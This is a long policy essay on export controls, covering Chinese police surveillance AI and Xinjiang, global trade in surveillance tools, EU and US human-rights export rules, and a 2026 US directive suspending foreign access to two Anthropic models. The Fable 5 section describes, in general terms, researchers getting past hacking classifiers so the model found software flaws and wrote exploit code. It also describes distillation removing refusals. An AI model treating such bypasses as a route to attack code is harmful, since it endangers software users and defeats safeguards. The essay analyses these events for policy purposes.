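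Police contracts also strengthened the companies that won them. Within two years of a first contract from a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half, and many were for commercial customers. *Data, AI, and the State* (Beraja 2022) suggests that one reason is access to police video, since footage of people's faces is valuable training data. Companies that worked for police forces with many advanced cameras released about two more commercial products over three years than those that worked for forces with few. The US government cannot stop Chinese police from sharing their own recordings.

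### Listed companies since 2019

Hikvision shows how well a listed company can do. Its revenue rose from 83.2 billion yuan in 2022 to 92.5 billion (about $13 billion) in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Profit fell by 15% in 2024, but the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records a 19% rise the next year on almost unchanged revenue. Hikvision reported that in the first quarter of 2026 its revenue grew by 12% and its profit by 36%.

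The listing may still have slowed Hikvision's growth. In 2024 its overseas sales and newer lines, such as robots and thermal imaging, together brought in more than its main domestic business for the first time. American pressure is a poor explanation for this shift, because the listing restricts what Hikvision can buy from the United States and has little direct effect on what it sells in China. The company itself cites adjustments in Chinese government spending and property investment.

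Hikvision's products have also kept improving. In 2025 it launched hundreds of products based on large AI models, which run in cameras, in local equipment and in central data centres. If much of the processing happens in the camera, the customer needs fewer of the powerful chips that BIS restricts. The accounts contain less information about where Hikvision gets its chips. The company says it has diversified its suppliers and manages its stocks carefully, but it still warns investors that technology restrictions could disrupt production.

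The listings ended some American partnerships. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the sanctions, according to Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* (2025). But in 2022 Nvidia posted that two other Chinese surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. Nvidia says those relationships have ended. In 2024 the American company Western Digital promoted its partnership with the camera maker Uniview at a police trade fair, months before the United States sanctioned Uniview over rights abuses. Controls that rely on a list of names miss companies that officials have not yet investigated.

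### How American companies helped to build the system

Chinese surveillance had relied on American suppliers for decades. Kang reports that American companies sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies over 25 years. Valentin Weber, who studies Chinese surveillance at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told him that "everything was built on American tech". In 2009, for example, IBM worked with the defence contractor Huadi on the Golden Shield, China's main national policing system.

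The evidence for these sales is strong. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (Kang, 2025) describes reporting based on more than 20,000 leaked emails from the surveillance company Landasoft, over 4,000 procurement bids, and classified plans that three outside experts judged authentic. IBM and the other companies that responded say they complied with all US export controls. They may be right, because the law had large gaps. The United States banned exports of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but the ban did not cover general-purpose products that police can also use.

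IBM's dealings with Landasoft are the clearest example of a supplier leaving too late. Landasoft resold i2, an IBM program that helps police find connections between people, and then copied it. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has prohibited sales to the Xinjiang police since 2015. In the autumn of 2015, Landasoft signed contracts with those police for its own version, so they no longer needed IBM. The mass detentions began in late 2016. Other evidence suggests that IBM's agents went on selling i2 in Xinjiang, but IBM says it has no record of this.

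Landasoft's software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police records on much of Xinjiang's population and gave people tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Officials then questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and most of them were detained. The Xinjiang government denies targeting any ethnic group and says it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime.

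Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, calls the role of AI in this persecution "central, not incidental". That seems right about how the authorities chose their targets, but much of the platform's work was combining databases and adding up scores, which takes little compute. The crackdown also depended on a great deal of labour. The authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers to go door to door and built more than 7,000 police outposts.

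The technology was also unreliable. Landasoft's engineers had to rush to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people whom the software had wrongly rated as high-risk, and a former officer found that cameras often misidentified people. A government willing to detain thousands of innocent people to catch one suspect does not need accurate software, so denying it better technology could make repression cruder without reducing its scale.

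Controls on ordinary business software might have worked better, at least for a time. Engineers told Kang that Chinese police preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign server, database and cloud software from companies such as Oracle, Microsoft and VMware. If they were right, this software, not AI chips, was the hardest part to replace during the crackdown. But banks and hospitals use the same programs, so a country-wide ban would have hurt many people unconnected to the police. If the ban had covered only sales to police, they could easily have evaded it by buying through resellers.

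Sales of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and sanctions. Chinese companies have since built on that technology and replaced some of it. In 2025, procurement notices still showed Nvidia and Intel chips in Chinese policing systems, and contracts to maintain older American equipment were common. Many of these contracts went to third parties that the original manufacturers may not control.

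### Avoiding complicity and raising the cost

Even if a control does not stop an abuse, a government can have good reason to keep its own companies from contributing to it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross defended the 2019 listings this way, saying they would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*. On this view, it is wrong to sell a tool to someone who will use it to persecute people, even if the buyer could get it elsewhere.

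The argument here is that Americans should not assist in repression, even if their refusal does not help a single Uyghur. Most people accept this principle in other cases. Few would excuse a locksmith who knowingly opened a door for a kidnapper because another locksmith lived nearby. Export controls should therefore be judged by how much American technology reaches the police. The 2019 listings reduced that amount without ending it, so by this standard they were a partial success.

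Avoiding complicity in repression is a much better reason to put police forces and their suppliers on an export control list than to restrict chips for a whole country. A company that sells a server to a children's hospital in Shanghai does not take part in repression, unless it has reason to think the server will go somewhere else. A broad ban therefore has to be justified by the risk of diversion or by national security.

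Washington has not applied the principle consistently either. Associated Press' *US government allowed and even helped US firms sell tech* (2025) reports that five Republican and Democratic administrations allowed or helped US companies to sell technology to Chinese police and surveillance firms. The Associated Press also found that four attempts in Congress to stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips through American cloud services failed between September 2024 and autumn 2025, after more than 100 lobbyists got involved. In November 2026, a House committee said that officials had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the chips were for companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military.

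Export controls add very little to the cost of face recognition, which weakens another defence of them, that they make repression more expensive. Suppose a server with eight advanced chips costs $400,000, about the average price in the trade data that SemiAnalysis examined. One server could recognise the faces of all 30 million people in the earlier example. If smuggling doubled its price, the police would pay just over one extra cent per person. Local authorities have spent far more than that on individual critics. Kang found that police in Jiangsu province spent about $37,000 to stop one farming family from petitioning over its land.

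The cost argument is much stronger for large-scale video interpretation. The 26,000 chips in the table would cost about $1.3 billion at the same price, and doubling that price would add $44 per person, enough to make a provincial government hesitate. Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people after buying AI, so a force that cannot get enough chips may have to pay more officers. Some would hire them, and others would probably watch fewer people.

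Higher prices will affect some buyers more than others. China's Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency and secret police, has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain restricted chips, according to a New York Times report summarised in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026). If the security services help decide who gets smuggled chips, they are unlikely to run short themselves. University laboratories and small companies will probably face shortages first.

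## Trade in surveillance AI and export controls written for human rights

Chinese companies also sell surveillance systems abroad, and American chip controls do little to stop them. Governments have written other export controls specifically to protect human rights. These suit the problem much better in principle, but the European version probably does not cover most face recognition, and EU governments approve about 96% of the surveillance exports they decide on.

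### Who sells surveillance AI, and who buys it

Beraja, Kao and colleagues, the economists who measured Chinese police purchases, also collected data on international trade for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. The data cover 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, in which 36 countries sold face recognition and related systems to 136 others. They have revised the paper several times, and these figures are from the April 2025 version.

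Researchers started with 1,300 references in a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report and confirmed that 313 described real deals. They then searched company websites and news reports, and added companies from a commercial database. Software picked out the seller, buyer and year, and a person checked each deal. China had the most export deals, with 250, compared with 215 for the United States. Chinese companies sold to 83 of the 100 largest economies, and American companies sold to 57.

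China exports a great deal of everything, so these counts alone do not show that it specialises in surveillance. The study therefore compares surveillance AI with 16 categories of goods linked to other advanced technologies, such as robots and drones. For each pair of countries, it records whether any trade took place in each category. China's advantage is then:

(China's rate for surveillance AI − China's rate for other technologies) − (the same difference for other exporters)

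Adjusted for distance and the size of each economy, this comes to 47 percentage points. The United States ranks second, with a figure more than 10 points lower.

One weakness is that the data on other technologies come from trade statistics, while the AI deals come mostly from announcements. If Chinese companies announce a larger share of their foreign sales than others do, the method exaggerates China's advantage. American companies might also hide sales to autocracies, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the comparison without the United States and found similar results.

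The buyers differ too. The study counts a country as an autocracy or weak democracy if it scores below 7 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10.

| Average number of deals per importing country | From China | From the United States | From all exporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies buy more surveillance AI, largely because they are richer. But China is 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, once the study accounts for the pattern in China's other exports. American exports do not favour autocracies and weak democracies in this way. Chinese foreign aid does not explain the difference, and American self-restraint probably doesn't either. Only three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced limits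 on such sales, and American exports favoured mature democracies more strongly before the first of those limits, in 2018, than after it.

The table also shows that Chinese companies made only about a quarter of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies. Suppliers in other countries, including democracies, made the rest.

### Unrest, imports and weaker elections

The timing of purchases is better evidence of what buyers wanted. Beraja and colleagues tracked unrest in each country from year to year, using a database of 18.4 million news-reported events, including protests, threats and violence. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI that year. They found no such increase in mature democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI or other advanced technologies.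 But imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

These estimates are only about two standard errors from zero, which is around the usual threshold for statistical significance. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a government to buy cameras and weapons from China in the same troubled years.

Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also had larger declines in election quality between 2005–07 and about 2020. Beraja and colleagues reject a causal interpretation of this correlation and suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater control. For example, a ruler tightening control may buy cameras and harass the opposition at the same time, and elections would get worse even if the cameras had no effect. Imports from the United States were associated with a similar decline, though that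 estimate is less certain, so the buyer's intentions probably matter more than anything specific to Chinese products.

Another comparison has the same problem and a small sample. Of the 21 countries that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, 1 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported little. If the six transitions were distributed at random among the 44 countries, the chance of at most one falling in the high-import group would be about 11%.

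The claims in *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* have changed somewhat between versions. The version Brookings published in January 2023 reported two findings and treated unrest as one feature of the countries that bought from China. Later that year, Beraja and colleagues made unrest a separate finding and added the decline in institutions. The 2025 version adds that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI in general, relative to their other technology imports.

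### What chip controls do to this trade

The data end in 2021, so they do not cover the effect of the 2022 chip controls. The controls probably had little effect on this trade, because they restrict chip exports to China, not China's exports of cameras and software, and face recognition needs few chips. But a chip shortage could limit exports of systems that use large models to interpret video, if the Chinese supplier runs the models in its own data centres.

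Chip controls could also push Chinese companies towards surveillance. A company without enough chips to train a frontier model can still sell products that need few, and police forces reliably buy them. In earlier work, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies became more likely to export after winning public security contracts. If the chip shortage pushes more companies into police work at home, some may later sell the same systems abroad. Nobody has measured whether this is happening, and developers such as Moonshot and Z.AI have kept building frontier models despite the shortage.

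### The 2013 rules on intrusion software

European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments well before the current dispute over chips. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes how the United Arab Emirates used software from Gamma International and Italy's Hacking Team against the activist Ahmed Mansoor, who is now serving a 15-year sentence. Ethiopia used both companies' products against journalists and opposition members living abroad. After these and similar cases in North Africa, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in 2013 to control "intrusion software" and network surveillance systems. The Arrangement is not legally binding, so each of its 42 members decides how to enforce the controls, and China is not a member.

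The new entry covered tools for creating, delivering and commanding intrusion software. It applied to tools based on their technical capabilities, regardless of who would use them. Security researchers need tools that do many of the same things. To prove that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to a software company in another country.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version of the Wassenaar rules in May 2015, researchers and security companies protested that they might need licences to report flaws or to help a foreign customer during an attack. Later that year HP found the rules too uncertain and withdrew its support from a Tokyo contest where hackers reveal flaws in phones so that the makers can fix them. The Bureau abandoned its draft. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability reports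 and responses to cyber incidents, and a new American version took effect in March 2022.

The rule was meant to protect activists but had therefore threatened people who make their phones safer, and governments have been cautious since. In October 2024 SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, observed that the EU's control list still included surveillance tools only if they were made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. Member states feared that a broader list would disrupt trade in legitimate security products.

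### The European Union's test

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 combines a list with a test based on human rights. Exporters need a licence for listed items such as spyware and equipment that intercepts phone calls. Article 5 can extend the requirement to unlisted items in two ways:

- The national authority tells the exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.
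- The exporter learns of such an intended use through its own checks and notifies the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The definitions make Article 5 much narrower than it sounds. It covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), these are items designed mainly for covert surveillance. An exporter is "aware" of misuse only if it has positive knowledge that the buyer intends it, and the mere possibility of misuse is not enough.

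Under the guidelines, cameras that film public places are not cyber-surveillance items, but face-recognition software that analyses stored video could be. SIPRI doubts that software that relies on visible street cameras could count as covert. If it does not, much of the trade that Beraja and colleagues measured falls outside Article 5.

Human Rights Watch objects that the rule relies on exporters to report risks when doing so could lose them a sale. The guidelines require exporters to take steps to inform themselves, and the German authority warns that wilfully ignoring risks may count as awareness. But a company that makes a few enquiries and gets reassuring answers will seldom have positive knowledge of a risk. SIPRI reported in 2024 that authorities and exporters had made little use of Article 5 and that companies seemed unsure how to apply it.

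Licences for listed items are far more common. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records 320 applications in 2024 to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Most were for telecommunications interception systems. Member states issued 293 licences and refused 13, down from 330 and 20 in 2023. Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, so a high approval rate does not prove that officials are careless.

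Outsiders cannot easily check where companies applied to sell a given technology, such as spyware, because the Commission's report lists technologies and destinations separately. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that, with so few exporters, more detail might identify them or expose commercial secrets.

To get around this, Human Rights Watch requested the underlying data from all 27 member states. Seven provided it and twelve refused or did not reply. The others had reported no such exports. The responses contained two cases that are hard to reconcile with a serious human rights test:

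- Bulgaria licensed exports of intrusion software, interception systems or both to Azerbaijan in 2022. Researchers had already documented Azerbaijan's use of such tools against journalists and civil society.
- A Polish supplier exported interception systems to Rwanda in 2023. Rwanda had used Pegasus, a powerful spyware program, against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Poland says that it assessed the risk of human rights violations and found none.

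Neither case proves that the exported equipment contributed to an abuse, since the records do not name the products or the companies. But the regulation is meant to prevent harm, so officials have to act on a buyer's past conduct before anyone can prove how the buyer used a particular machine. The Polish answer is especially weak, because reviewers who find no risk in selling interception equipment to a government known for hacking its critics are unlikely to find a risk in other sales.

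Swedish exports show a different gap. MSAB, a Swedish company, makes tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents, and trade data show exports to India every year from 2023. The Swedish authority said such tools may fall outside the definition if they were not specially designed for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Indian officials had used MSAB's tools against dissidents, although researchers have implicated those officials in using spyware against activists and journalists.

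The Commission told The Record that member states are responsible for deciding which exports to allow. It has begun reviewing the regulation, and its public consultation closed on 15 October 2026. The most useful change would be to publish each licence with its technology, destination and type of buyer, because journalists and researchers often know more about a foreign police force than a licensing office does.

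### American rules and the listing of NSO Group

The United States has long required licences for police equipment on human rights grounds. Under these crime-control rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) generally views applications favourably, case by case, unless there is civil disorder in the destination country or a risk that someone will use the item to violate human rights. Since 2020 the Bureau has also considered that risk when it reviews most other controlled goods. But it can only do so for items that need a licence, and many of the servers and programs that American companies sold to Chinese police did not need one.

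In July 2024 the Bureau proposed to fill part of this gap by controlling exports of face-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. According to Export Compliance Daily, it argued that the technology lets governments "target victims at a higher rate". Exporters would need a licence for most countries other than NATO members and a few other allies. A companion proposal would require licences to send any item on the Commerce Control List to police and security agencies in countries under a US arms embargo.

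This definition fits street surveillance better than the EU's does, because it doesn't require the surveillance to be covert. It still leaves hard cases, such as National Law Review's example of an airport system that scans travellers' faces to show them their gate but stores the images where police can search them. In their comments on the proposals, the Committee to Protect Journalists and other groups asked for more openness about exports and for a control on remote biometric identification, a category that doesn't depend on a single kind of scan.

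An export rule in one country has little effect if buyers can get the same goods from another. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative to spread similar tests. More than twenty governments have endorsed its code of conduct, published in March 2023. They promise to consider human rights when they license goods that buyers could use for serious abuses, and to share information about risks. The code is voluntary and has no common list of forbidden buyers, so a government can consider human rights, approve the sale anyway and still comply.

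The United States went much further against NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. In November 2021 the Bureau put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on the Entity List because governments had used their products against journalists, activists and officials. To list an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it is acting or might act against American national security or foreign policy interests. Human rights are not the formal test, but this standard is broad enough to include abuses. It also lets Washington overlook abuses by a company it finds useful.

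The listing made it difficult for NSO to buy American technology and made investors nervous. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped its talks to buy NSO's hacking tools after the White House objected. But, as with Hikvision, the listing had little direct effect on what NSO could sell, because Israel, not the United States, licenses exports of Pegasus.

NSO's affiliates have also kept their access to other markets. Human Rights Watch reports that Circles, a phone-tracking company that merged with NSO in 2014 under an American private equity owner, has licences to export from Bulgaria until 2028. Bulgaria, an EU member, has thus licensed a company closely tied to one that the US lists for enabling repression, which suggests that these governments coordinate little. There is no evidence that Circles' products were among those sent to Azerbaijan.

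### A rights test compared with a performance threshold

The chip controls and the European rules pick out very different sales:

| Sale | Chip performance threshold | EU human rights rules |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s for a hospital in Shanghai | Licence needed | No licence needed on human rights grounds |
| Face recognition on a few weak chips, for police using visible street cameras | No licence needed | Probably no licence needed |
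| Spyware for a foreign intelligence agency | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Phone-extraction tool for a foreign police force | No licence needed | Depends on the tool's main purpose |

A performance threshold is easy to apply because anyone can calculate a chip's score from its specifications and get the same answer. But the score is the same whether the buyer is a hospital or a secret police force, and manufacturers can design chips to stay under the threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20.

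Under a rights test, an official can approve the hospital and refuse the police. But to do this well, the official has to predict how a buyer will behave for years after the sale, usually with poor information and sometimes under pressure to help a local company. The buyer can lie or use an intermediary. Beraja and colleagues included sales to private companies in their data partly because governments often buy through them.

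The failures in Europe come more from how much the rights test leaves open than from the idea of such a test. Officials must consider a buyer's record, but they don't have to refuse an export, however bad that record is. A better rule would have some of the threshold's certainty. It would list technologies by what they do, such as scanning crowds or intercepting calls, and presume denial for any police or intelligence agency that a court or UN body has found responsible for serious abuses. Officials could still make exceptions, but they would have to justify an approval instead of a refusal. The experience with intrusion software suggests that the rule should exempt security research from the start.

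Such a rule would not bind Chinese companies, the largest exporters. It could still affect many sales, since about three-quarters of the deals in autocracies and weak democracies were with suppliers from outside China. If all the buyers who were refused turned to China instead, the rule would keep democracies from taking part in repression but would not reduce it. Spyware is a more promising target for controls, because a good intrusion tool is harder to replace than a face-recognition system that dozens of companies can supply.

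## Restrictions on access to models

In June 2026 the US government used export law for the first time to stop foreigners from using AI models that never left their developer's servers. The order covered two models, lasted less than three weeks, probably did little for safety, and divided people by nationality without published criteria. Access controls can still do things that chip controls cannot, especially against misuse, but only while the developer holds the model and no equally capable model is free to download.

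### From chips to running models

Until then, export controls on AI had dealt almost entirely with chips. The AI Diffusion Rule would have added the weights of some models (the billions of numbers that make up a model), but BIS never enforced it. Weights are a file, so sending them abroad looks much like any other export. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends questions to the developer's servers and receives only the answers, not the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had told companies that remote use of software was not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the industry has relied widely on those opinions.

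The government was newly worried that models had become good at breaking into computers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was released to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

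### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said Anthropic refused the government's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

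On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users, including Americans.

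On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the requirement, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), applied only to Mythos. For four days, selected organisations could therefore use the less guarded version while the public could not use the more guarded one. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its next models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* treats this as a government restriction too, although OpenAI received no comparable public order.

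Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick completely withdrew the June controls on 30 June, citing the Bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

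### What attackers and defenders lost

When Anthropic repeated the Amazon test on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable kept nothing in the report from attackers. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone with the report and access to those models could check its results by repeating the test.

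Officials still had reason to worry about what else the bypass might allow. Mythos could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and three days after the launch nobody could be sure that a small gap in Fable's safeguards would not lead to a larger one. Briefly suspending Fable while engineers checked would have been a reasonable precaution. Taking Mythos from vetted partners is much harder to defend, because they already had the version with fewer safeguards and were using it to protect software.

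American partners lost access to Mythos for two weeks, and some foreign partners lost it for longer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that companies and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. It also notes that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and unpatched systems, and that AI may already find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The interruption therefore probably exposed few of these users to attack. Its more lasting effect may be to make foreign governments want their own AI.

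A later test gives some idea of how long such a restriction could keep hacking skills scarce. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights within days. British and American government testers gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded once, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. In a separate exercise, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt at about £65. At that price, one success would cost roughly £650 with Kimi K3 and £100 with the best closed model. The difference would deter few criminals, although real defenders might notice the failed attempts.

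The gap was much wider on harder tasks. The testers also asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models got as far as running arbitrary code on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Restricting access to a closed model can therefore delay the most difficult attacks, but it does little to prevent routine ones.

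### Nationality, notice and criteria

The directive made access to a general-purpose tool depend on citizenship or residence. It affected all customers because Anthropic could not tell which of them met that test, but a company facing a similar order in the future may be able to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. For a public service with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean collecting passports or residence papers from all of them. Such checks would exclude people without papers and would not stop a spy using a stolen American identity.

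The same test could have shut out employees who were needed to repair the safeguards. Rozenshtein also worries about the longer term because American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers.

The secrecy came from Commerce's power to inform a company privately that a certain export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used this power for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Commerce had never before applied the power, which was designed for narrower cases, to every foreigner. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence and criteria behind the decision. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether Commerce had tested other companies'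 models against the same standard.

This last question mattered because the government and Anthropic were already fighting in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. His reaction does not prove that the order was a punishment, and the limits on OpenAI's release two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about more than one company. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether a restriction was motivated by security or retaliation.

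Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models but objects to how it used that power. Mayer Brown suggests publishing the technical parameters that cause concern. Officials could, for example, set a limit based on how many serious flaws a model can exploit in a standard test. Such a rule would treat all developers equally and not depend on a user's nationality.

### Is remote use an export?

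Commerce cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for the ban, which also covered civilians in countries such as Norway.

Both powers require an export, re-export or transfer. Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule applies when someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model's answer releases neither, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

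The government could reply that giving a rival access to a model amounts to releasing it slowly, because the rival can train its own model on enough of the answers. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

The government could better argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. But this argument supports restricting only those answers, not harmless ones such as a translated recipe. To justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate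 the two kinds.

The House also seems to have doubted that BIS had this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Together with BIS's own opinions, the bill makes the critics' case the stronger one, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to clarify an existing power.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* summarises the company's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the company no longer had a ban to overturn.

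The November rule on rented chips largely avoids this dispute, because BIS requires the licence when the chips go to the data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because they pose less of a threat. The June letter did not distinguish between uses.

### Developers' own bans

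American developers were excluding customers before the government told them to. OpenAI began blocking access to its programming interface from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to any company more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, such as China. A Chinese company could therefore no longer get access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

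Ownership is a better guide than an employee's nationality to who controls a company, and a restriction based on ownership still lets a Chinese citizen working for a French firm use the model. A regional ban is less precise because it also blocks people like a student in Shanghai. Unless she finds a way around the ban, she is left with domestic models that must follow Chinese censorship rules.

Many people find ways around regional bans. A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", that resell access and make users harder to trace. This can be worse for safety than open access, because a developer that sees only the reseller cannot easily spot one dangerous customer among thousands. A regional ban therefore improves safety only if it stops more attackers than it makes harder to trace.

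### Distillation and safeguards

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains another model on the rest. The three American agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this to American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was common practice, including among American companies.

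"Core" seems too strong a word, given the agencies' own figures. The agencies count billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, whereas DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion. Even 15 billion would be only 0.1% of that. Still, a small number of good examples can matter a great deal late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with R1 to teach smaller models to reason. Distillation probably saves a company much of the work of teaching its model difficult skills, but it can't replace the rest of the training.

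A model trained to copy another model's skills does not get all of the original's safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers are separate systems that stay on its servers. Refusals of dangerous requests carry over only if the training examples include them, and a company that wants useful answers has reason to remove those examples. Further training can also weaken refusals that the receiving model already had. The new developer can add its own safeguards, but once it publishes the weights, users can remove them.

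One protection partly carries over to distilled models. When Fable's classifiers block a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a distiller who asks for attack code does not get Fable's answer. The distiller can still copy Fable's general programming skill, which is also useful for attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the British and American hacking tests, although this alone does not show that distillation was the cause.

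In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and Commerce to put the accused laboratories on the Entity List. She thinks both measures would give American developers more time for safety. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Commerce had listed none of these laboratories over distillation by mid-October.

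Developers have moved faster. Zhou reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help extract the model's reasoning. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their limits in November on using their outputs to train outside models. These measures seem to have some effect, since one of The Business Times' sources partly blamed them for the delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5.

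Companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model from third parties without ever contacting the developer (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*), which is harder to prevent. These sales also threaten privacy, because the conversations may contain medical questions or confidential work. A ban on selling them without the users' consent would help both safety and rights.

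### China's draft of October 2026

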